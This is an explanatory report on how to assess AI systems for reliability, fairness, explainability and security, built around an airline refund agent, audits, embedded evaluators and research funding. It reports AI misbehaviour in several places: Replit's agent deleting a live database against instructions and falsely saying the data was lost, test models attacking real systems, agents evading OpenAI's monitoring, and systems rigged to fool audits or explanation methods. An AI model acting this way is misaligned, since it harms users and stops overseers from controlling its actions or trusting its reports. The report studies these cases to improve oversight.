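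People also check more when the evidence is easy to reach. In Kim and colleagues' study, 189 of 308 participants never clicked a link to a source. Warren and colleagues put the evidence for each claim on the same screen as the AI's verdict, and 64% of their 208 participants opened every document. Those participants accepted 73% of correct verdicts and 36% of incorrect ones, and explanations did not significantly change either rate. Explanations did make people less likely to read all the evidence, which could be a problem if the explanation is wrong.

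Reading an agent's steps is a less reliable check. In a small trial in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people often approved wrong results because the steps looked reasonable. They judged 39% of the failed tasks correctly with a flowchart of the agent's process and 65% with a display focused on the outcome, although the tasks weren't balanced between the two displays.

The airline could apply these findings by showing staff the booking date, fare and insurance record beside each decision. Staff can check those facts in seconds. They still have to read a customer's letter to check whether it describes a health reason, so an explanation saves less work there.

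### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Most papers that propose explanation methods report no such experiment. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database search. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in their titles or abstracts. The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their methods on people.

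The true share is probably higher, because the search terms didn't include "user study", a common name for this kind of research, and the search would have missed any experiments that a paper's abstract didn't mention. Suh and colleagues cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which about one in five tested explanations on users. But even one in five is low for methods meant to help people understand something. Some of the tests were also weak, such as those that asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable.

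### Whether a good track record is enough

Some philosophers argue that people can justifiably rely on an AI system without any explanation. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. Durán and Formanek applied this view to computer simulations in 2018 and called their version computational reliabilism. Their evidence for reliability was checks of the software and its results, tests under varied assumptions, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

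Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, a precedent that the philosopher Alex London pointed out in 2019. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives an example from AI, AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It has made more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction are very accurate, so it seems reasonable to believe the next prediction.

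Critics reply that a record covers only the conditions it came from. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home could have denied patients with asthma the care that kept them alive. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed its accuracy.

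A reliabilist can answer that the hospital needed a record of how the model performed in use, just as a drug needs clinical trials. That is a good answer, but such a trial might have revealed the problem only after patients had died. The comparison with drugs is also weaker when a vendor can replace a model overnight, because aspirin remains the same chemical.

A record is also useful only if someone acts on it, and individual users often don't. In an experiment described in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people learned the correct answer after each piece of advice, but the assistant still persuaded them 61% of the time after four errors in a row. The airline would therefore need to monitor the agent's record itself instead of expecting customers or staff to notice a decline.

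The other objection comes from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, who argued in 2022 that people have a right to explanations of decisions that affect them, because they need explanations to plan and to defend their own interests. If the agent refuses a customer's request and she hears only that it is right 99.9% of the time, she can't tell whether the refusal was a mistake. If the airline tells her that it refused because she had no insurance, she can send proof that she did.

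A true reason that the customer can check is enough for an appeal, so this objection doesn't require the airline to explain the whole network. The agent's explainability requirement already includes giving such a reason, and no record, however long, can replace it.

### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, people should use models they can understand instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. She argued that an explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it.

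Her best-known example is a set of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from one Florida county, they were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used by US courts. Anyone can see that the first rule depends on sex and argue about whether it should.

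How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the task. Caruana and colleagues built a readable model of pneumonia deaths that matched the more complex methods they tried, and doctors could see and remove the misleading effect of asthma in it. Readable models commonly do this well on tables of meaningful facts, such as age and medical history. For images, Rudin and colleagues reported in 2019 that a model that explained its choice by comparing parts of a bird with examples lost up to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. No readable model comes close to a modern language model at conversation. An airline could therefore use a readable model to score refund claims for fraud, but not to talk to customers.

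People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can see how it works. In 2021 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large errors, perhaps because they had too much information to consider. The asthma case suggests that readability is more useful for letting experts inspect a model before anyone relies on it.

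## Outside audits and records of systems in use

Regulators and passengers usually can't experiment on an airline's refund agent themselves because they don't have a copy of it. They can rely instead on outside auditors and on records of what has gone wrong since customers began using the agent.

### Paired audits and the instability floor

To check an agent for bias, an auditor can submit the same case twice, changing only a protected attribute such as the customer's sex. The flip rate is the share of these pairs that get different decisions. Because the paired cases are otherwise identical, the differences can't be explained by one group having weaker cases. But the flip rate measures only one kind of fairness. An agent that decides both versions of every case the same way can still make more mistakes about one group than another, as the theorem on conflicting error rates shows.

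An agent can also change its decision when the case has not changed, and an auditor who runs each version of a case only once may mistake this noise for bias. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the noise using FairMedAgent, their software for auditing AI agents that make medical decisions. They ran 16 invented patient cases ten times each on a model that their software reported as Claude Haiku 4.5. Each run produced six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient to hospital.

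When the researchers compared pairs of runs of the same case, 8.7% of the decisions differed. They call this rate the instability floor. It was lowest for moving a patient to intensive care (2.2%) and highest for advising caution with controlled drugs (17.9%). Most of the disagreement came from a few borderline cases, and all ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision. Across six models, the overall floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range. An auditor therefore can't assume that a floor measured for one model or kind of decision applies to another.

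The decision about controlled drugs may have varied most because the researchers gave the agent no criteria for it. The refund agent's answers would probably vary more on whether a letter describes a health reason than on whether a customer booked within 24 hours. A high floor can therefore mean that the airline needs a clearer rule.

A small pilot shows that noise could be mistaken for bias. When Bellibatlu and colleagues described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, 6 of the agent's 24 decisions changed. When they repeated the original description word for word, 5 of 24 changed. Without that repeat, an auditor might have reported that the patient's background altered a quarter of the decisions. The researchers do not claim that the pilot shows bias. It had only four cases, and the wording of one prompt differed by accident.

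### Why a flip rate at the floor doesn't show fairness

An auditor might subtract the floor from the flip rate and conclude that an agent with nothing left over is fair. Bellibatlu and colleagues prove that this is a mistake. Suppose the agent grants a request with probability *p* if it comes from a woman and *q* if it comes from a man. Two runs of the woman's request disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the man's with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). One run of each disagrees with probability

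*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = average of the two floors + (*q* − *p*)²

Bias raises the flip rate by only the square of its size, so a ten-point bias adds one point. For example, if the agent grants borderline requests from women 50% of the time and the same requests from men 60% of the time, the floor is 50% for women's requests and 48% for men's. The flip rate is 50%, one point above the average of the two floors. An auditor who measured the floor only on women's requests would find no excess.

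Counting how many changes go in each direction works much better. Among 1,000 such pairs, about 300 would favour the man and 200 the woman. If the agent were unbiased, each changed decision would be equally likely to go either way, and such an uneven split would almost never happen by chance. This test needs only one run of each version, but it can miss biases that cancel out, such as when an agent favours men in business class and women in economy.

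Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend running both versions many times in random order, reporting each kind of decision separately, and using the same settings as the live system. Taking a majority vote of five runs removed only 39% of the floor. At a temperature of zero, three of the four models they ran on their own computer gave the same results on every run, but the results from a model on a company's server still varied, which fits the evidence on batch effects.

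Auditing at a temperature of zero can also distort the result if the airline runs its agent at a higher temperature. Suppose a customer's sex moves the chance of a refund from 49% to 51%. In the simplest case, where the decision depends on a single token, the agent would always refuse one customer and always pay the other at zero, although the bias customers face is only two percentage points.

The researchers varied an explicit one-line description of the patient. Real records reveal a person's background through names, addresses and writing style, so an agent that ignores an explicit description could still respond to these cues.

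### Tuning a system to pass

The owner of a system can sometimes improve its audit results without improving the system. Volkswagen did this with diesel cars for years before US regulators exposed it in 2015. The cars' software recognised the conditions of an emissions test and reduced emissions only during the test. An airline that knew an auditor's test cases could train its agent on them, or add code that recognises them and applies stricter rules.

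Owners can manipulate explanations as well. The attribution methods LIME and SHAP rely on altered copies of a case. Many copies are unrealistic, so a second model can learn to tell them from real cases. In 2020 Slack, Hilgard and colleagues used such a model to build a system that decided real cases by race and the altered copies by a harmless feature. The explanations mostly pointed to the harmless feature.

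An auditor can make such tricks harder by keeping the test cases secret and drawing them from real requests. The auditor could also resubmit several hundred requests from last month's logs and count how many decisions change. If many more change than expected from the instability floor, the agent under audit probably isn't the one that served customers. This check works only if the logs are genuine, and the auditor may need access to the airline's computers to confirm that.

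### Why a security pass expires quickly

A simple security audit runs a fixed collection of known attacks and reports how many succeed. Developers can adjust a defence until all of these attacks fail, but real attackers can adapt their attacks to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences for language models against attackers who adapted to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

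Running more recorded attacks can't close this gap, because an attacker looks for the exception instead of choosing at random. A useful audit report therefore describes how skilled the testers were, how long they had and what they knew about the defence. The airline should repeat the test when researchers publish new kinds of attack and after its own updates. A gate written in code holds up better where the rules are exact.

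### What auditors can see

What an audit can establish depends on the auditor's access.

| Access | What an auditor can check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Decisions on the auditor's own cases, flip rates, resistance to attacks | Why the model decides as it does, and whether customers get the same version |
| Internals | Activations, parameters and unedited written reasoning | How the company trained the model and how it monitors it |
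| Staff-like | Training records, internal tests, monitoring systems and what employees know | Whatever the company withholds |

The experiment with a planted hidden objective showed how much access can matter, since only the teams with the model's parameters and training data found the objective. Apollo Research studies whether models work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough: companies use models internally long before release, many risks depend on the company's procedures, and models may recognise a test. The paper cites an attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose well before outsiders would normally have tested the model.

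METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) is good evidence for this argument. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring and learned that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. They couldn't have learned this by querying a finished model. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to every such run for its most capable models.

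### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators have often worked under tight control. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its report before publication. In a broader exercise for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including those models' unedited reasoning.

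In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious users or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require them to redact sensitive information.

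The first major report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), showed how much this power matters. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, did the work of about two and a half full-time people, and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They took no payment. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but wouldn't have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

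A committee of the UK Parliament then asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied that the company couldn't give the committee the full report because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, including on evidence that METR considered open to several interpretations. They are still better off than with only Anthropic's word, because METR had no financial stake in the answer and could disclose that redactions had removed important evidence.

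In November, OpenAI named four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

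OpenAI's publication terms are in some ways stricter than METR's at Anthropic. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although it will study at least one. OpenAI can also ask for redactions and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

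OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. Talking to employees helps evaluators find problems they didn't know to look for. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

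These assessments concern how AI companies build and control their models. An airline couldn't use them to check whether its AI agent pays the right refunds, because that also depends on the airline's policy, tools and customers. The airline needs an audit of the whole system it runs.

### Compulsory audits from 2028

Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the audits start in 2028.

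Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science is ready to support it. An accountant checks a company's figures against settled rules, but AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

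This is a strong objection to treating an audit as proof that a model is safe. It is weaker against audits of narrower facts, such as whether a company ran the tests it described or whether its monitors cover every internal use. Auditors can check those facts now, and METR's discovery of unmonitored training runs shows that such checks can matter. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests, not only access, according to EconoTimes.

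### Three failures that earlier checks missed

Records of use can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then reported that the data could not be recovered, though Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

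The agent had been instructed not to touch the data, but nothing in the software prevented it. The refund agent's cancellation tool has the same weakness, and an assessor can find it before any failure by checking the agent's permissions. Replit's agent also wrote that it had "panicked", which is poor evidence of the cause.

In a second case, answers got worse although the model hadn't changed. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, September 2025) attributed a decline in Claude's answers in August and early September to three separate bugs in the company's serving systems. One sent requests to servers with the wrong configuration. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a third sometimes excluded the most probable token. Anthropic's tests didn't capture the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.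 Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about.

The routing bug at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model. Even if every affected answer had been wrong, the average score on a test run through the same servers would have fallen by less than one point, which is within the noise of most benchmarks. In the worst hour, the bug affected 16% of that model's requests. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive tests and running them continuously on its live systems. An airline that tests its agent only before launch would miss this kind of failure.

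The third case is a model from Epic, a medical records company. Hundreds of US hospitals used it to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked its warnings for 38,455 hospital stays.

| | Patient developed sepsis | Patient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model gave a warning | 843 | 6,128 |
| Model gave no warning | 1,709 | 29,775 |

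Epic's model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its warnings were correct. When one patient had sepsis and another didn't, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 76–83% in Epic's documentation. Epic objected that the study hadn't included the tuning hospitals should do before using the model.

A 2024 follow-up by Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, suggests one reason results can look better than they are. Using scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked such pairs correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than guessing, using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. Much of the apparent success therefore came after doctors already suspected an infection, when a warning was least useful. Epic revised the model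 in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data, so these results may not apply to the newer version.

### Why incident counts don't give failure rates

Public collections of AI incidents rarely include how often people used each system. Nobody outside Replit knows how many sessions its agent had completed without deleting a database, so Lemkin's case shows that this failure can happen but not how likely it is. Waymo's record is much more informative because it includes the mileage.

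People also report some failures far more often than others. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The case became public because he kept a screenshot and took the airline to a tribunal, which ordered it to pay him in 2024. Nobody knows how many other customers got similar advice and did not pursue a claim.

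Suppose the refund agent makes 100 mistakes in 100,000 decisions, the most the airline's reliability requirement allows. In 60 of them it pays a customer too much, and in 40 it wrongly refuses one. If no overpaid customer complains and one in 20 of the wrongly refused customers does, the airline hears about two mistakes. It would still hear about only two if overpayments rose to 600, even though the agent would be far over the limit. Reviewing a random sample of decisions avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on who complains.

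A company that keeps complete logs can search them for incidents instead of waiting for reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached real computer systems during tests. One model had uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and another had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Publishing the number of transcripts searched makes the finding much easier to interpret than a list of incidents alone, although a search can miss incidents it wasn't designed to recognise. The tests also lacked the usual safeguards, so the number of incidents found is weak evidence of how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use.

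The cause is also open to dispute. The same outside partner built the tests for all four models, and the test environment accidentally misled them. The Next Web therefore treats the incidents as a problem with how companies obtain tests rather than as four separate model failures. But a developer could require its models to check that a target isn't real before attacking it, and by that standard the models failed too.

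### Duties to report incidents

California and New York have laws that require frontier developers to report the most serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the act applies to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

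These deadlines make it harder for a developer to keep a serious incident from the authorities, but they won't show how often AI systems fail. California's definition covers events such as a model causing injury after its developer loses control of it, so most ordinary errors don't qualify. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law, and the public will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

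Neither law requires an airline to report that its AI agent wrongly refused thousands of refunds. To learn about such failures, a regulator could require the airline to publish how many decisions the agent made each month, how many of them staff reviewed at random, and how many of the reviewed decisions were wrong.

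## Which research gets done and what investment could buy

Producing this evidence costs money, so what assessors can establish in a few years depends partly on the research that governments, companies and charities fund now. Counts of published papers give a rough picture of current research, but they vary with how the counters define safety research.

### How much AI research is about safety

The newest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences have accepted since 2019. A language model classified each paper by subject from its title and abstract. The number about AI safety rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of that year's papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), with one of the three 2026 conferences still to come.

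The definition covers only risks from the most advanced models and from models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Research on truthfulness, reliability and explainability is in a separate category, as is research on fairness, so a paper on testing a refund agent for bias wouldn't count as a safety paper. Papers on methods for looking inside models do count, and they are the largest group, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Only 55 papers dealt with tests of dangerous capabilities and 53 with monitoring. These counts probably understate the work on these subjects, because companies and institutes publish much of it in reports and blog posts.

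Other studies counted different sets of papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts safety and ethics separately and includes three venues that specialise in ethics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* searches conference papers for keywords about "responsible AI", which includes privacy, fairness, explainability and security. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from ETO, a research-tracking project at Georgetown University, covers English-language AI research well beyond the main conferences. Its definition, set out in ETO's *How we define AI safety*, includes robustness, explainability, bias and testing but leaves out most work on privacy. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities.

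| Count | Period | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | 2025 | 6.1% |
| *Whose Safety?* | 2025 | 6.4% safety, 6.0% ethics |
| Stanford HAI, general conferences | 2025 | About 8% |
| ETO | 2018–2023 | About 2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020–March 2025 | 12.5% |

The counts also show different trends. Stanford HAI finds that the share of responsible-AI papers at general conferences has been flat since 2019, while the narrower definition gives a 25-fold rise at three of the same conferences. Both could be true if safety papers had displaced papers on fairness and privacy, but if Stanford's 8% included all of the 6.1% that the narrower count found in 2025, only about 2% would be left for those subjects. *Whose Safety?* puts ethics alone at 6%, with about two-thirds of recent ethics papers at general conferences. Stanford's keyword search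 therefore probably misses many relevant papers.

Even with a fixed list of keywords, the number of safety papers depends on whether it includes those that also match ethics keywords. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) found 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords and 609 that matched both. Including the second group raises the safety total by 21%.

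ETO's share is lower because it compares safety with a much larger body of work, including applied research. Its later figures suggest that the share has risen slightly. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019–2024, or 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over the same years, roughly a tenth of all AI research. Safety would then make up just under 3%, less than a third of medicine's share.

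More papers don't necessarily mean more reliable knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot in which one researcher read ten safety papers and found no independent verification in any of them. Because the sample was so small, the true share of safety papers with independent verification could still be as high as a quarter. Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing before release, while attention to problems in deployed systems, such as bias, declined.

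Nobody has a comparable count of research spending. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 41% of companies with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend $25 million or more on responsible AI, but that sum includes staff, software and lawyers as well as research. The survey is more useful as a guide to demand: 74% of organisations considered inaccuracy a relevant risk and 71% were working to reduce it. For explainability the figures were 36% and 23%, and for fairness 30% and 22%. Research that depends on business customers for funding is therefore likely to favour reliability over the other properties.

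### What specialists would fund

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security from 1 to 5. Importance was how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). Tractability was how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey ranked the 76 areas with enough answers by multiplying their average importance and tractability ratings.

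| Area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7–8 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 14 | 4.14 | 4.20 | 14–15 |
| Explainability | 40 | 4.00 | 3.43 | 7 |
| Verifiable and robust architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Formal verification | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
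| Feature and circuit analysis | 60 | 3.43 | 3.17 | 6–7 |

Specialists agreed most about evaluation and monitoring. Their ratings of evaluation methods were typically within about 0.7 points of the average. They disagreed most about verifiable architectures, where ratings were typically about 1.7 points from the average, a large spread on a five-point scale. That area's average importance rating of 3.92 therefore combines the ratings of people who thought it vital and people who saw little use in it.

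The exact ranks mean little. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, forecasting new capabilities as models grow, which got a perfect score. All six fairness areas and all four accountability areas, including auditing, went unranked because too few respondents rated them, which isn't evidence that they matter less. Respondents also answered between late December 2024 and early March 2025, when agents were much less capable.

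The survey's definitions also affect its ratings. A refund agent that wrongly refuses thousands of customers does far less than $10 billion of damage, so research that would prevent this could rate poorly and still be a good investment for an airline. The two-year limit disadvantages formal verification and other work that is slow to produce results.

A later exercise on security also found that many of the most important priorities were among the hardest to carry out. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* summarises a 2026 paper that the security company wrote with RAND and others, drawing on more than 20 experts. The most important priorities tended to need government action or deep technical research. The most cost-effective were shared resources, assessment protocols and practices for responding to incidents. O'Brien and colleagues had found the same pattern for access control,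 which scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability.

### What DARPA's explainability programme bought

Completed programmes provide evidence of what investment has bought, beyond the expectations recorded in surveys. The best-known example is Explainable AI, which the US military's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2017 to 2021. It aimed to create models that people could understand, with little loss of accuracy, and to help people trust them appropriately and manage them well.

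Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams trained neural networks to produce explanations, others used models with a readable structure, and still others fitted a simple model to the behaviour of an opaque one. They worked on tasks such as classifying images and controlling simulated vehicles or game characters.

DARPA required its teams to test explanations on people, which most research on explanations does not do. The teams compared people who received explanations with people who saw only the system's decisions. They measured satisfaction, trust, task performance, and how well people could predict what the system would do. About 12,700 people took part, according to a 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues.

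All the teams found that people preferred systems that explained their decisions, but improving people's own decisions was harder. Explanations helped only when the task was difficult enough for people to need them, and those that took too much effort to understand could make performance worse. The retrospective also reports that explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, but later experiments make that hard to accept as a general rule. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, for example, heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions.

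The programme produced a public software toolkit, better methods for testing explanations on people, and a useful account of when explanations help, but no general way to establish that an explanation is faithful. Its main measures concerned users, who can be satisfied with an explanation that misdescribes the system. It's hard to say how much of the progress DARPA's money caused, because people who had managed the programme wrote the retrospective and many other researchers worked on explanations during the same years.

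DARPA's later programme on defending models against deceptive inputs, which ended in 2024, had a similar result. It produced software that researchers still use to test defences, but no general defence exists. In both cases, the funding did more to develop tests than to develop methods that reliably passed them.

### Programmes now under way

DARPA has since moved towards mathematical assurance. Its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme combines neural networks with explicit rules that engineers can analyse. Bloomfield and Rushby, who wrote their report for this programme, recommend research on new ways to identify hazards, layered systems of guards, evidence for AI that interprets camera images, and a better understanding of how people and machines reason together. A newer programme, AI Quantified, seeks mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and ways to tell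 when a guarantee for one set of problems extends to another.

In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, the programme based on the guaranteed safe AI proposal. In late 2025 the agency dropped a plan to fund a dedicated organisation to develop AI for the programme, because it expected general-purpose models to be able to use the programme's mathematical tools. It put more effort into the tools instead. AISI's Alignment Project gives grants for research on keeping AI systems under human control. It began with £15 million in July 2025 and had £27 million by February 2026, when it announced its first 60 projects.

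The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness, with help from the National Science Foundation and NIST's AI centre. It also asked NIST and other agencies to develop the science of evaluating AI. The plan set no budget for either. NIST has since produced a draft method called TEVV-Athlon. According to Pan and colleagues, its four stages are to state the objectives, build an evaluation for the context, take the measurements and question the evidence. The last stage would help an airline catch a faulty answer key before relying on the score.

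The Singapore Consensus gives the broadest list of priorities. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft, and Song and colleagues grouped the results under assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The priorities include measurements precise enough to reduce the need for large safety margins, and secure facilities where outside auditors can examine a model without exposing a company's secrets. It also identifies research that competitors would gain from sharing, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information. But it doesn't rank its priorities, so a funder with a limited budget can't use it to decide what to leave out.

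### Comparing the investments

The table compares the main options against the four requirements for the refund agent. The evidence for each option comes from work on particular systems, so it shows that the approach can be useful but not how much a given investment would achieve.

| Investment | Requirement it serves | Best sign that it works | Main cost | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
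| Measurement science and repeated runs | Reliability and fairness | Cuadron and colleagues' corrections to the airline tasks moved GPT-5 from last of three models to first | Expert time to check tasks and answers | Behaviour in conditions nobody tested |
| Repeatable serving software | Explainability, by making reruns comparable | Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers out of 1,000 | Slower or more expensive computing | Whether the repeated answer is right |
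| Verification | Security, and reliability where rules are exact | Seven tools settled all 62 questions about networks for aircraft components | Writing an exact specification | Whether the specification says what people want |
| Interpretability | Explainability and security | The three teams that could look inside a model and its training data found its planted objective | Specialist time and access to parameters | That no other explanation fits |
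| User studies | Explainability | Jabbour and colleagues found that heatmaps didn't clearly protect clinicians from biased predictions | Recruiting people who know the task | Whether an explanation is faithful |
| Auditor access | Security, and checks on evidence for the others | METR and Redwood Research found unmonitored training runs at OpenAI | Staff time and protecting secrets | Whatever the company withholds |
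| Incident reporting | Reliability and security | Waymo can calculate crash rates because it publishes mileage | Recording all use and reviewing a sample | Failures that haven't happened yet |

Several of these investments make others more effective. For example, an airline that pays for repeatable software also gets cheaper tests of explanations. Suppose a tester changes one booking fact in 100 cases, and the agent's decision changes in 12. If the agent changes 8.7% of its decisions even when the case stays the same, as the medical agent in Bellibatlu and colleagues' experiment did, the tester should expect about nine changes anyway and would need many more runs to establish that the fact mattered. With fully repeatable software, all 12 changes must come from the altered record, though its wording rather than its meaning may have caused some of them.

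Publishing usage figures alongside incident counts would greatly improve incident reporting for a small extra cost. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. Nobody can tell from those totals whether AI became less reliable or people used it more. Pan and colleagues propose registries that also publish the number of systems in use and their hours of work or tool calls. Companies already have most of these figures, so the main obstacle is getting companies to share them.

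Stanford HAI found a similar reluctance to publish comparable test results. Nearly all developers of leading models report scores on tests of ability, but only one of the seven models it examined had results for more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks. Better benchmarks won't help buyers much if developers don't publish their scores on them.

### Understanding first or testing first

Supporters of interpretability argue that tests can't distinguish a model that follows the right rule from one that uses a shortcut, so only understanding how the model works can justify trusting it in new situations. Supporters of testing reply that researchers still can't tell whether most explanations of how a network works are correct, whereas a test gives a usable answer now if there is a reliable way to judge the model's outputs.

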